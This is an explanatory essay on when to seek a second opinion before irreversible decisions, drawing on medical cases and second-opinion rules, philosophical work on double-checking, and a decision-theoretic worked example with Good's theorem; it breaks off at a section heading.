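# Seeking a second opinion before irreversible decisions: the medical model, other experts and AI systems

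## What a second opinion is and what makes a decision irreversible

A second opinion is a further judgement on the same question, which a person seeks from another adviser before acting on the first. People are often told to get one before doing something that cannot be undone, and in medicine the practice is routine. In 2025, for example, an X-ray showed a mass behind the knee of Henry Nell, a South African kicker who played arena football in the United States. Doctors diagnosed parosteal osteosarcoma, a rare and slow-growing bone cancer, and a local oncologist recommended amputating the leg. Nell and his wife, a physical therapist, travelled to New York for a second opinion from Nicola Fabbri, a surgeon who specialises in preserving limbs. Fabbri proposed removing only enough bone to eliminate the tumour and supporting the knee with donor bone and metal plates. The operation took about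 eleven hours and Nell lost two ligaments, but he kept the leg. According to CBS News' *Kicker told to amputate leg after cancer diagnosis beats the odds*, he was playing again within a year and remains free of cancer.

This is one case, and it made the news because of its ending. Patients rarely get headlines when a second surgeon also recommends amputation, or when their cancer spreads while they look for another surgeon. The outcome also doesn't prove the oncologist wrong, because amputation would have removed the tumour too, and Fabbri could not promise beforehand that the ligaments would survive or that Nell would play again. The case raises the general question of when someone with one adviser's recommendation for an irreversible step should ask another adviser, whether a doctor, some other expert or an AI system, and when it is reasonable to act on the first recommendation.

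### Kinds of second opinion

Researchers define a second opinion differently. The systematic review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* (Greenfield, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021) counted any case in which a patient who already had one doctor's opinion obtained another doctor's on the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis. *Seeking a second medical opinion* (Shmueli, Davidovitch and colleagues, 2017), a telephone survey of Israeli adults, counted only visits to another specialist in the same specialty about the same medical concern. This narrower definition excludes ordinary referrals, such as when a family doctor sends a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist to answer a question the family doctor left open. *Second opinions in medical oncology* adds that the further opinion must be independent. The review *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* also requires independence,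 and notes that patients often intend to return to their original doctor afterwards.

Even under the narrow definition, people seek second opinions for different reasons. The 344 Israelis who had obtained one gave Shmueli and colleagues 422 reasons. Doubt about the diagnosis or treatment, the reason people usually think of, accounted for 38 percent of them. Another 19 percent were a search for a sub-specialist. Nell's trip to New York seems to fit this group, since he went from a local oncologist to a surgeon with a rarer skill. A patient who does that wants a better judge more than an additional one. In 15 percent of the answers, the reason was that earlier treatment had not worked, so these patients sought a second opinion after acting on the first.

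Patients are not the only people who seek second opinions. Doctors consult colleagues about difficult cases, or take them to a tumour board, where specialists discuss a cancer patient's treatment together. Many hospitals routinely have a second pathologist or radiologist review slides and scans. In the 1970s, insurers in the United States began to require second opinions before certain planned operations, mainly to contain costs. These second opinions serve different purposes. An insurer may consider its programme a success when fewer people have surgery, while a patient may benefit from a second doctor who properly explains why the operation is necessary.

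Some laws require doctors to get a second opinion. In England, the Care Quality Commission tells patients that a doctor who wants to give electroconvulsive therapy to a detained psychiatric patient too unwell to decide about it must first request a second opinion from a doctor the commission appoints. The same rule applies after three months of medication if the patient does not agree to continue or is too unwell to agree. Neurosurgery for mental illness requires a second opinion even when the patient wants the operation and is not detained, and two people who are not doctors then join the appointed doctor. Ordinary surgical patients in the United Kingdom had no legal right to a second opinion when Shmueli and colleagues wrote, although health professionals rarely refused to arrange one. Israeli law has given patients this right since 1995, and several American states passed similar laws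 in the 1990s.

In Germany patients choose whether to get a second opinion, but rules govern how it is offered and who may give it. Since December 2018 people with statutory health insurance have been entitled to a free second opinion before certain planned operations, at first hysterectomy (removal of the womb) and operations on the tonsils. *Does the second opinion directive in Germany reach the patient?* (May, Könsgen and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. The doctor who recommends the operation must tell the patient about the right at least ten days before the operation. The surgeon or clinic due to operate may not give the second opinion, and the doctor who gives it needs at least five years of full-time practice and a further qualification in teaching or training. In April 2020 the Federal Joint Committee (G-BA), which decides what the statutory insurers cover, extended the right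 to amputation for diabetic foot syndrome, a poorly healing wound that can reach down to the bone. According to G-BA's *Amputation beim Diabetischen Fußsyndrom* (2020), the aim was to help patients weigh less invasive treatments, such as cleaning the wound surgically or improving the blood supply, and to prevent medically unnecessary amputations. The extension was in force by July 2024, when KVBW's *Abrechnung im Zweitmeinungsverfahren* (2024), a billing guide for doctors in Baden-Württemberg, listed these amputations alongside knee replacement and several operations on the spine.

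Second opinions also differ in what the second adviser knows. A pathologist who examines a slide without seeing the earlier report gives a blind second opinion. A surgeon who has read the patient's letters and heard what the last surgeon wanted to do gives an informed one. Doctors appointed by the CQC also give informed opinions, since their task is to decide whether a proposed treatment is appropriate. *When a second opinion appointed doctor attends policy*, from RDaSH, a health service trust in the north of England, still requires them to reach their own judgement. *Second opinions for spinal surgery*, a scoping review, describes an arrangement between the two, in which an orthopaedic surgeon and a specialist in physical medicine made independent recommendations about patients referred by other doctors, and offered physiotherapy when they agreed that surgery was unnecessary. "Independent"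 in such descriptions often means that the second doctor has no stake in the operation, though the doctor may still know the first opinion.

### Degrees of irreversibility

For practical purposes, an irreversible decision is one whose effects nobody can undo later, or can undo only at a cost close to that of the original harm. Without a narrow definition, a rule about irreversible decisions would apply to everything, because strictly speaking every decision is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have worked and can never get those hours back. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, running from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. Where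 an action falls depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke, and whether anything can substitute for what it destroys.

How reversible a decision is depends largely on what can substitute for the thing lost, and Verbruggen distinguishes the thing itself from the function it performs. A prosthesis restores much of a leg's function, more for an office worker than for a professional kicker, but it never restores the leg. A family that sells its house can buy another of the same size for the cost of the fees and the move. If they want that particular house back, the buyer must be willing to sell it.

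Decisions can also become harder to reverse over time. An employee who resigns on Monday may be able to withdraw the letter on Tuesday, but three months later somebody else has the job and going back is much harder. Deleting data can be easy or impossible to reverse, depending on whether there is a backup. The person deleting it can usually make a copy first, which helps more than any adviser's view on whether the files are still needed.

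Sunstein distinguishes two reasons why irreversible losses can trouble people. The first is the loss of flexibility. While information is missing, it is worth people giving something up to keep a choice open, even one they may never use. He remarks that people would give up a great deal to keep the option of having another child, even if they aren't sure they want one. A hysterectomy removes that option. The second reason is that some losses differ in kind from anything that could make up for them. What is lost need not be infinitely valuable, but no sum of money can replace it with something of the same kind. Losing a limb seems to be such a loss, unlike selling most houses.

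A decision is not objectionable just because its effects are permanent. Cancer patients, for example, hope their cancer never returns. The *Mental Health Act 1983*, which governs psychiatric treatment in England and Wales, counts a treatment as irreversible only if it has "unfavourable irreversible physical or psychological consequences".

Jeff Bezos made a similar distinction for business in Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2015. He called decisions that are "irreversible or nearly irreversible" one-way doors and wanted managers to make them slowly and after much consultation. Most decisions, he thought, are two-way doors, which capable individuals or small groups should go through quickly. He worried that large companies apply the slow procedure to everything and therefore invent less. Two categories are easier to remember than a scale, but they leave open how to treat a decision such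 as handing in a resignation letter.

### When waiting is irreversible too

The situation may change while someone seeks a second opinion. Sunstein points out that, with climate change, a policy of waiting and learning can itself produce results that are irreversible or very expensive to reverse. A tumour that grows while the patient looks for another surgeon may reach tissue that the first surgeon could have spared. Greenfield and colleagues list critical delay to treatment among the possible harms of second opinions. The German directive excludes malignant disease on the ground that operations for it are more urgent and more often unavoidable, but German cancer patients can still get a second opinion by other routes.

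The risk of a delay depends on the case. Nell's tumour had been growing for years before anyone found it, and his operation took place three weeks after his playing season ended, so a trip to New York probably added little risk. The same trip could be a mistake for someone with a fast-growing cancer.

Trying to save a badly crushed leg leaves open the option of amputating later, whereas amputation is permanent, but the attempt has risks too. *Primary amputation vs limb salvage in mangled extremity*, a systematic review of the scoring systems that surgeons use for such injuries, advises against deciding on the first evaluation in most cases. But if an attempt to save the leg fails, the patient faces an amputation anyway, after more operations and in a weaker state. The review describes a comparison by Bondurant and colleagues of 43 patients who had lost a leg after a severe open fracture.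 Among those whose surgeons had first tried to save the leg, 21 percent died, and this group had more operations and longer hospital stays than those who had early amputations. The numbers are small, and surgeons may have chosen early amputation for a different sort of injury. Some other studies in the review found that patients functioned worse after early amputation.

The *Mental Health Act 1983*, as it stood in March 2025, allowed doctors to bypass the usual requirements of consent and a second opinion in urgent cases, but it set a stricter test for irreversible treatment. Doctors could give reversible treatment if the patient needed it immediately to prevent a serious deterioration, but they could give irreversible treatment only if the patient needed it immediately to survive.

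### Why medicine serves as the model

Second opinions are easier to study in medicine than in almost any other field. Because doctors are licensed, a patient can find another one with recognised competence in the same question. Scans, biopsy slides and letters can pass from one doctor to the next, so both judge the same facts. Doctors also expect patients to seek second opinions, and *Orthopedic surgeons’ and neurologists’ attitudes towards second opinions* cites earlier surveys in which 16 to 42 percent of patients did so. Because the two opinions concern the same question, researchers can count how often they differ.

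In practice, second opinions often don't work this way. May and colleagues surveyed 102 German patients who faced one of the operations covered by the directive. Of these, 75 said that someone had told them of their right to a second opinion, but only 44 knew from their doctor that they could take their records along, and 32 had learned where to find an authorised second doctor. In the Israeli survey, a third of those who sought a second opinion chose a specialist whom a friend or relative had recommended.

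The conditions for a useful second opinion are mostly weaker outside medicine. A homeowner can ask a second estate agent whether to sell, but if both agents earn a commission only on a sale, their agreement is poor evidence that selling is wise. Someone thinking of resigning asks friends, who have no relevant training and have heard only one side. Lawyers and accountants are closer to the medical model because they are licensed and a colleague can read the documents in a case.

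AI systems are a newer source of advice. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language, and a chatbot is a product built on such a model. People type or speak a question, sometimes adding a test result or a contract, and get an answer within seconds, at any hour and often for free. The model has no professional licence and usually has only the part of the record that the user thought to supply. There is no settled custom about whether its answer should count as a first or a second opinion.

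### Three views of when to ask

There are three competing views on when to seek a second opinion. The first is to always seek one before an irreversible step, however good the first adviser seems. The second is to seek one only when it could change the decision. The third is that it is better to choose one trustworthy adviser and rely on their judgement.

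## The case for always checking before an irreversible step

A check on an irreversible step can help only if it comes first. Someone who buys a coat in the wrong size can take it back after finding out at home, but a surgeon who removes the wrong kidney finds out too late for the patient.

This is a reason to check, but it doesn't yet support a rule, because a patient could accept it and still decide each time whether a check was worth the trouble. The case for a rule depends on the state people are in when they make that decision. A patient who has just learned of a tumour is likely to be frightened, may have only days to choose, and has usually heard one doctor explain one plan. If fear, hurry and early persuasion impair people's judgment, they also impair their judgment about whether they need a second opinion. A rule that the patient adopted when calmer, or that somebody else imposed,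 settles that question in advance.

### Rules and case-by-case judgement

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2024), writing in *Inquiry*, defends rules of this kind by arguing that it can make sense to check that the door is locked every time one closes it, even though one often knows that one has just locked it. He draws on John Hawthorne and Amia Srinivasan's point that people cannot always tell what they know. A person who misremembers locking the door may feel just as sure as a person who remembers correctly, so under the seemingly more efficient rule "check unless you know", both will skip the check and the first will leave the door unlocked.

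Suppose, for illustration, that a surgeon misremembers which side to operate on once in every thousand operations, and in half of those cases feels no doubt. If she consults the notes only when she has doubts, she will still operate on the wrong side about once in two thousand operations. If she always consults them, she will catch those errors too, provided the notes are right and she reads them properly. The drawback is that she will check the notes hundreds of times when her memory was already correct.

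Weatherson compares this reasoning to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow whichever rules produce the best results overall, even when breaking a rule would do no harm. A rule to check the notes before removing an organ can therefore be a good one even though, in nearly every operation, the notes only confirm what the surgeon remembered.

He also explains why people who are already persuaded find it hard to correct themselves. They know how the parts of their own view support each other and have a much vaguer idea of how a rival view fits together. He compares them to people who wanted to climb a mountain but are on top of a small hill, and who stay there because every step leads down. A patient who has had three appointments with one surgeon is in a similar position, because the scan, the biopsy and the proposed operation all fit together and nobody has explained another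 plan. Rechecking the same reasoning can catch a mistake in it but will rarely produce the alternative. Henry Nell, the kicker with the bone tumour, could have reviewed the case for amputation many times without thinking of donor bone and metal plates.

### Why check what one already knows?

Many people who ask for a second opinion do not distrust the first adviser. They may even know that the adviser is right, in the ordinary sense of knowing something from a reliable source. If so, it is unclear what they are still trying to find out.

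Philosophers' standard example comes from Brown (2008), *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*. A student spends a day with a surgeon, who examines a patient with a diseased left kidney and decides to remove it that afternoon. When the surgeon reads the patient's notes with the patient already anaesthetised, the student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate without checking, given what it would mean to remove the wrong one. Friedman (2019), in *Checking Again*, has a similar case in which the doctors know that they have to amputate your right arm, but you still hope that they look at your chart before they start.

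Most people side with the nurse, but it is harder to say why she is right. If the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased, she can use that knowledge to decide which kidney to remove. Some philosophers have concluded that a person may inquire only into what she does not know, a principle that its critics call the ignorance norm. Dennis Whitcomb, who defends it, compared continuing to inquire after gaining knowledge to continuing to eat after being nourished. On this view, the surgeon's check is sensible only if she doesn't know which kidney is diseased. Otherwise, it is a mistake or an empty gesture.

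Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, rejects this choice. She defines double-checking as genuinely inquiring again into something one already believes and remembers having believed, so forwarding an order confirmation to calm an anxious friend does not count. She argues that people can double-check while they still know the answer, because they can know something without being in a perfect position to judge it. In one of her examples, a woman knows that she locked the door but goes back to try the handle to be certain. In another, a man remembers packing a small bottle of hot sauce on Monday and looks in his bag on Thursday so that he will still be confident when he travels on Saturday. Woodard calls this resilience, meaning that new evidence is less likely to make him abandon the belief. In a third, a scientist knows from light microscopy that certain dense bodies exist in blood platelets and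 looks for them again with an electron microscope. The two instruments work by different physical processes, so an error in one is unlikely to turn up in the other.

All three benefits have counterparts in a second medical opinion. A patient may want to be certain before losing a leg. She may also want to stay convinced during the week before the operation, when relatives send her articles about people who recovered without surgery. The third benefit, sensitivity to error, matters most for avoiding a wrong operation. It means that the belief would have changed if a particular thing had gone wrong. A surgeon working from memory would believe she should remove the left leg even if she had confused two patients that morning, but after reading the notes she would believe it only if the left leg was recorded there.

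Weatherson also relies on sensitivity, and his example of the coffee scales shows that a check requires a second source. Florian weighs his beans on his best scales and gets 24 grams, then wonders whether the scales still work. Weighing the beans on them again won't tell him, but weighing them on his old, less accurate backup scales can. Similarly, asking a surgeon whether she is sure mostly tests whether she will repeat her answer, while a second surgeon with somewhat less experience may still notice what she missed. But when the backup scales show 27 grams, Florian learns only that something is wrong, not which scales to believe.

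Much of the support for the ignorance norm comes from how odd it sounds to say "I know that I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did". Woodard replies that it sounds normal to say that you know you bought them and are double-checking to be sure. She argues that inquiry requires some openness to being wrong, but that people can have this without giving up the belief. She adds that the opposing view penalises careful people. On that view, if two students both know the answers in an exam, the one who finishes early and checks her work would lose her knowledge while checking, whereas the one who runs out of time would keep his.

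Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, defends checking without giving up the idea that inquirers aim at knowledge. He argues that it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. If Ann has asked her roommate to wake her at seven, the roommate is right to knock at seven even if Ann woke two minutes earlier, because the roommate can't know that. People press the lock button on a car key a second time for the same reason. Haziza thinks the surgeon is in the same position. She wants to know which kidney it is but isn't completely sure that she does, so she checks to secure that knowledge. Woodard says she is after something better than knowledge, but both accounts make it reasonable for her to open the file.

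### Whether high stakes remove the knowledge

Another possible solution to the puzzle is that the surgeon doesn't know which kidney is diseased after all. Brown was arguing against theories on which knowledge depends partly on how much is at stake. On these theories, the same memory of the morning's clinic might give the surgeon knowledge when she is chatting about the case over lunch, but not when she is holding a scalpel. A common test compares what a person should do as things are with what she should do on the assumption that her belief is true. If the surgeon could assume that the left kidney was the diseased one, she could skip the notes, but as things are she should check them. Because the two answers differ, she lacks knowledge on these theories, and checking the notes is an ordinary attempt to get it.

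This theory would strongly support the rule. If an irreversible step raises the stakes enough, one adviser's word, however reliable, never amounts to knowledge for someone about to take that step. But the theory also implies that people lose and regain knowledge as the stakes change, even when their evidence stays the same, and Woodard takes this as a reason to doubt it. She thinks a weaker link between knowledge and action is enough. Someone who knows something may act on it but doesn't have to, and she may check again first.

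Weatherson is a more surprising opponent of this use of the theory, since he holds that knowledge depends on a person's interests. He used to think that this view required denying either that the surgeon knows or that she should check, but he became dissatisfied with both answers. He now says that she can know and still have a reason to check in a way that sets her knowledge aside. Courts similarly exclude evidence that might well be accurate. The surgeon wants a belief that would have changed if her memory had failed, and she can't get one by consulting her memory.

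Weatherson is less sympathetic to another of Brown's characters, a man who has known for weeks that his friend's wife was having an affair but says he kept quiet because he wanted to be absolutely sure before damaging the marriage. Weatherson thinks this makes no sense if the man really knew, since waiting gave him nothing he lacked. The surgeon at least checks something, whereas a patient who puts off an operation for a month "to be sure" and asks nobody has only delayed it.

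These arguments don't fully support the rule. Woodard mainly claims that people who know something may double-check it. She considers the stronger claim that they sometimes must, and suggests two ways to defend it, but does not endorse it. One is that high stakes call for something better than knowledge, and the other is that some people rightly hold themselves to a higher standard. She also mentions that the surgeon's duty may be practical, or come with her job, and have little to do with what makes a belief rational. That kind of duty may be enough to support a rule about irreversible steps. The surgeon should read the notes because a patient could lose a healthy kidney, and this reason applies whether or not skipping them would also be a fault in her thinking.

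### A duty to check when judgement may be impaired

Palmira argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check* that whenever people receive a strong enough warning that their reasoning may be faulty, they ought to double-check, and may not simply keep their belief in the meantime. In his example, Andrea adds up the price of her dinner in her head and gets $45. Then someone she trusts tells her that she has taken a pill that very probably makes people bad at arithmetic without their noticing. The pill has had no effect and $45 is correct, but Andrea has no way to tell. Philosophers call such a warning higher-order evidence because it concerns how well she has reasoned rather than the prices themselves.

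He defends the duty by asking what usually happens to people who respond in this way. Pills normally have their intended effect, so in most situations like Andrea's the sum would be wrong, and a person who checked would find that the bill was really, say, $43. Andrea can check directly, with a calculator or by asking the manager, or indirectly, by taking a test for the drug or finding out whether her informant is reliable.

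If fear and hurry act like a mild version of the pill, a patient facing an irreversible operation has a standing warning about her own judgement. This extends Palmira's argument beyond his own cases, and it needs evidence that fear impairs such decisions enough to matter. The duty he describes also doesn't depend on how much is at stake. In one of his examples, a secret service has credible intelligence that another country will launch a nuclear attack on the capital, and he says it may rationally believe the report. It surely should still inquire further, but he attributes this to a practical duty. On his account, then, irreversibility is a practical reason to check, and a warning about one's judgement is a separate reason.

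Falbo, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, thinks the reasons to check are practical in both kinds of case. She imagines that you and a friend, equally good at arithmetic, work out what each of you owes for a meal. You get $32 and your friend gets $37. Before you can look at the bill again, the chef sets fire to the restaurant and the bill burns. Nobody needs the answer any more, so you have no duty to work it out, but you still shouldn't feel confident about the $32. Falbo concludes that Palmira has the order wrong. The disagreement first undermines the belief, and whether to inquire then depends on whether you need to know. Often it is enough to suspend judgement.

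This objection changes little for a patient with a tumour, because she does need to know and can't leave the question open forever. Another of Falbo's examples is a bigger problem for a rule of always checking. A pilot in a small, unpressurised plane calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then sees from the altimeter that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving people sure of themselves. Repeating the calculation would be pointless, since she would do it with the same impaired mind, so she plans to land at a closer airport. Telling her to check again would be bad advice unless it meant asking somebody else, and even then the closer airport might be the better choice, because that plan doesn't depend on her calculation. Similarly, a patient who doubts her own judgement may be able to choose a treatment that leaves the operation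 possible later.

### Rules that bind

Most rules that require a second opinion apply whether or not anyone feels unsure. Where the English rules on psychiatric treatment require one, a psychiatrist with no doubts must still request it, and a patient who is sure about wanting neurosurgery cannot waive it. The American insurers likewise based their requirement on the operation, regardless of anyone's doubts.

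Many assisted-dying laws require two doctors to agree that a patient qualifies, and some building authorities require an independent engineer to check a structural design. Germany's directive is weaker because patients whose doctors tell them of their right to a second opinion don't have to use it. The ten days' notice still gives a hurried patient some time to think, if the doctor keeps to it.

Such rules also keep a check from implying distrust of the people involved. Weatherson gives the example of an inspector sent on a random visit to a business he inspected only days earlier. He knows everything is in order, but it is his job to look, and a system with random visits works better than one without them. When every psychiatrist has to request the second opinion, the request is not an accusation. A patient who asks for one herself may worry about offending her doctor, and a general rule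 would spare her that worry.

It is hard to measure how many errors these rules catch. Weatherson argues for reading the notes because busy surgeons sometimes misremember a meeting from a few hours earlier. That is plausible, but we would need to know how often it happens. Counting the second doctor's objections isn't enough, because an objection may correct a mistake or introduce one. After an irreversible treatment, nobody can see how the same patient would have fared under the other plan. Counting objections also misses the doubtful treatments that doctors never propose because they know a colleague will review them. And a required check can become a second signature given without thought, a familiar problem with double checks in nursing and forensic science.

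### When to stop

If a surgeon should check her notes because she might be wrong, the same reason seems to require her to check again afterwards. Weatherson illustrates this problem by continuing Brown's story. The surgeon raises the scalpel, then puts it down and rereads the notes for the seventeenth time in seventeen minutes. When the student asks why, the nurse gives the same answer as before: she knows which kidney it is, but imagine if she removed the wrong one. That was a good reason for the first check but is a very bad one for the seventeenth, although the kidney is just as irreplaceable. Weatherson explains that the first check protected the patient against a lapse of memory, while the seventeenth protects only against the surgeon having misread the same page sixteen times.

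This works for repeated looks at one page, but a third surgeon may know of a technique that the first two had never used. Friedman deals with this harder case, in which every check is new and adds something. Her example is a person who turns off the stove, then looks at the dial, looks again, feels the burner, phones a neighbour to go over and check, and finally asks a friend because the neighbour might be unreliable. The person's evidence improves at nearly every step, but something has clearly gone wrong.

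Friedman's diagnosis depends on her view, which Woodard disputes, that anyone who genuinely inquires has suspended judgement. On this view, the person checking the stove goes from believing that it is off to suspending judgement, testing, and believing again. At first the evidence justifies belief but still leaves room for a moment of reasonable doubt, so a double-check is fine. As the evidence accumulates, doubt stops being reasonable. Someone who has just been talking to Joe on a sofa at a party can't sensibly claim, on leaving the room, to have no view about whether Joe is there. Another check would then require unreasonable doubt, even if it would add a little more evidence. Friedman doesn't think that this always happens after a fixed number of checks. The number varies from case to case and may depend on what is at stake.

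Palmira's view faces the same difficulty, since fifty trustworthy people might warn Andrea about the pill, one after another. Palmira replies that each time she checks and gets $45 again, she gains evidence that she is calculating the bill reliably, until the next warning is too weak to require a response. This helps only when the checks agree, and like Friedman's answer, it leaves her to judge when she has checked enough.

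The rule "always get another opinion before an irreversible step" has a serious weakness, because it still applies after the second opinion. The step is still irreversible, and the second doctor can also be wrong. Taken literally, the rule requires a third opinion and then a fourth, and the patient's tumour grows in the meantime. If she decides for herself when to stop, she is back to judging case by case, in the state of mind that the rule was meant to protect her from. She may be too frightened to ever feel that she has asked enough people, or she may dislike the first recommendation and stop as soon as somebody makes a different one.

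The natural reply is to put a number in the rule. It would then require one further opinion from someone qualified to judge the same question, and the patient would meet it by getting that opinion, whether or not she feels certain. English psychiatric law likewise fixes the number of further judges for each kind of treatment. A patient can do the same by deciding, before the first consultation, to see two surgeons. The number is somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but fixing it stops her from searching endlessly or until she finds a doctor who agrees with her. Whether two opinions are better than one or three still depends on what another opinion is likely to change and what the patient would lose by waiting for it. The rule also leaves open what she should do if the second surgeon disagrees with the first.

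## The case for asking only when the answer could change the decision

Decision theorists judge a second opinion by how it could change what a person does. If a patient would have the operation whatever the second surgeon said, his answer can't improve her decision, and she may as well save the fee and the time. If one of his possible answers would make her cancel, the consultation is worth something, and she should go if it is worth more than the fee and the time. They call this worth the value of information, meaning how much learning something before deciding improves the expected result of the decision.

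The statistician Leonard Savage described a businessman who is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He finds that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he decides to buy without knowing the result. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, retells the story and similarly concludes that, from a practical point of view, people should stop gathering evidence once nothing still available would change their choice, or once anything that might change it is not worth the effort or expense of getting.

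### A worked example

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation and the patient, given that advice, thinks there is an 85% chance she needs it. An operation she doesn't need would do 100 units of harm, counting pain, disability and money together. Going without one she needs would do 60. The numbers are invented, but they fit a drastic operation for a serious condition that is not usually fatal.

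If she has the operation at once, she loses 100 units in the 15% of cases where she didn't need it, an expected loss of 15. If she refuses, she loses 60 units in the other 85% of cases, an expected loss of 51. With only one opinion, she should have the operation.

Now suppose she can see another surgeon who is right 85% of the time, whether or not the patient needs surgery, and whose errors are independent of the first surgeon's. Of 2,000 patients like her, 1,700 need the operation and 300 don't. The second surgeon recommends it to 1,445 of the 1,700 who need it and advises the other 255 against it. Of the 300 who don't need it, he advises 255 against it and recommends it to 45.

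When he agrees with the first surgeon, about 97% of the patients need the operation, so they should go ahead. When he disagrees, 510 patients hear that they don't need it, but exactly half of them do. For these patients, the operation has an expected loss of 50 and refusing it has an expected loss of 30, so they should refuse. As a result, 45 patients have a needless operation and 255 miss one they needed. Their losses total 19,800 units, an average of 9.9 across all patients. Without the second opinion the average was 15, so the consultation is worthwhile if the money, worry and delay it involves add up to no more than 5.1 units per patient. If the delay harms only the patients who need surgery, the limit is 6 units of harm for each of them.

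With or without the second opinion, 300 of the 2,000 patients get the wrong treatment. The patients still gain from it because most of the mistakes are now missed operations, which do 60 units of harm, and few are needless operations, which do 100. A patient who thought both mistakes equally bad would gain nothing from this surgeon's opinion.

The result is sensitive to the numbers, as the table shows. In every row, missing a needed treatment still costs 60 units.

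| Chance that she needs treatment | How often the second adviser is right | Cost of needless treatment | Value of the second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | 100 | 5.1 |
| 85% | 95% | 100 | 11.7 |
| 85% | 75% | 100 | 0 |
| 70% | 85% | 100 | 19.2 |
| 95% | 85% | 100 | 0 |
| 85% | 85% | 20 | 0 |

An adviser who is right 75% of the time cannot change this patient's decision. If he disagrees with the first surgeon, the chance that she needs the operation falls from 85% to about 65%, and at 65% she should still have it. Only an adviser who is right more than about 77% of the time could change it.

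In the last row the patient can stop the treatment, such as a course of tablets, and starting it needlessly means a loss of only 20 units. Starting at once has an expected loss of 3. If the second adviser disagrees, the chance that she needs the treatment is again 50%, but starting it now has an expected loss of 10, against 30 for going without. She should start the tablets whatever he says. His opinion would be useful only if he were right more than about 94% of the time, and even an adviser who never made mistakes would reduce her expected loss by just 3 units. Irreversibility matters here because it makes one of the mistakes more harmful, so there is more to gain from avoiding it.

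### Thresholds for treating and for asking

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave a general solution in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They derived two threshold probabilities of disease from the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. If the patient's probability of disease is below the lower "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. The test is worth doing only between the two thresholds, where its result decides whether the patient gets the treatment.

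A second opinion can take the place of the test. On the present evidence, the patient in the example should have the operation only if the probability that she needs it is at least *H* / (*H* + *B*), where *H* is the harm of a needless operation and *B* is what a needed one saves her. Here that threshold is 100/160, or 62.5%. A free second opinion from the surgeon who is right 85% of the time could change her choice if her starting probability is between about 23% and 90%. The range narrows to 26% to 88% if the consultation costs her 2 units, and to 30% to just over 85% if it costs 5.

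At 85% she is near the upper edge, which is why the opinion is worth so little to her. It would be worth most, about 26 units, to a patient at 62.5%, who has no reason to prefer either choice. People often seek a second opinion when the first doctor sounds unsure, and this calculation supports doing so.

### Good's theorem

The example illustrates a general result that the British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If evidence is free, looking at it before choosing never lowers the expected utility of the choice, and raises it whenever the evidence has some chance of making another option better. Expected utility is the average of how much a person values each possible outcome, weighted by probability. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two earlier sources of the idea, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published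 in 1931.

The proof is short. Let *k* stand for the possible answers, P(*k*) for the probability of each, and EU(*a* | *k*) for the expected utility of option *a* once the person has heard answer *k*. Then the two courses have these values:

- Choosing now: max over *a* of [ Σ P(*k*) × EU(*a* | *k*) ]
- Asking first: Σ P(*k*) × [ max over *a* of EU(*a* | *k*) ]

Someone who asks before deciding can choose the best option for each possible answer, while someone who decides now must choose one option whatever the answer would have been. Asking can't leave her worse off in expectation, because she can still choose the same option whatever the answer. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that can set a different tax regime in each state. If it only wants to maximise total income, it loses nothing by having this freedom, because it could still set the same regime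 in every state.

The theorem is about expected value, so a particular person can still do worse by asking. In one of Pettigrew's examples, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units, and going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. You would stay in, but then you learn that it isn't raining, so you go out. It turns out to be windy, and you get 6 units instead of 8. In the surgery example, the patients who do worse by asking are the 255 whom the second surgeon talks out of an operation they needed.

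Good also relied on several assumptions, and a real second opinion may break any of them. One is that the evidence is free in every sense. Ahmed and Salow point out that this leaves out the money needed to check a tax return with every accountant and the time needed to read everything on a subject. Pettigrew's remedy is to subtract the money and time spent, then compare what remains with the other things a person could do.

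Asking must also leave the value of the options unchanged. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography who can first learn the villain's identity. This would spoil the novel, so she reasonably prefers not to know. Likewise, a patient who hears two surgeons disagree and then has the operation anyway may go into it more frightened than if she had seen only one.

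The person must also interpret the answer correctly. Good's proof covers evidence that shows which of several mutually exclusive propositions is true. A mistaken second opinion can still meet this condition, because the patient learns only that the surgeon gave this advice, which is true even if the advice is bad. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves people uncertain about what they have learned.

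But the theorem can fail for someone who takes answers at face value. Pettigrew imagines a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner replies "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, he replies "teal or ochre". A listener who believes the words will give teal a 50% chance after either reply, so she will accept a bet on teal that was bad before she asked and is still bad. A surgeon who tells every patient that an operation "could help" has a similar effect. His patients should consider how likely he would have been to say this if the operation were useless.

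Ahmed and Salow conclude that "look before you leap" is less obvious advice than it seems. They propose instead that people should make their act depend on the answer to a question whenever they can do so freely. Looking is a good idea when it lets them do this. For a patient, this means working out before the appointment what she would do if the second surgeon said yes and if he said no.

### When waiting itself brings information

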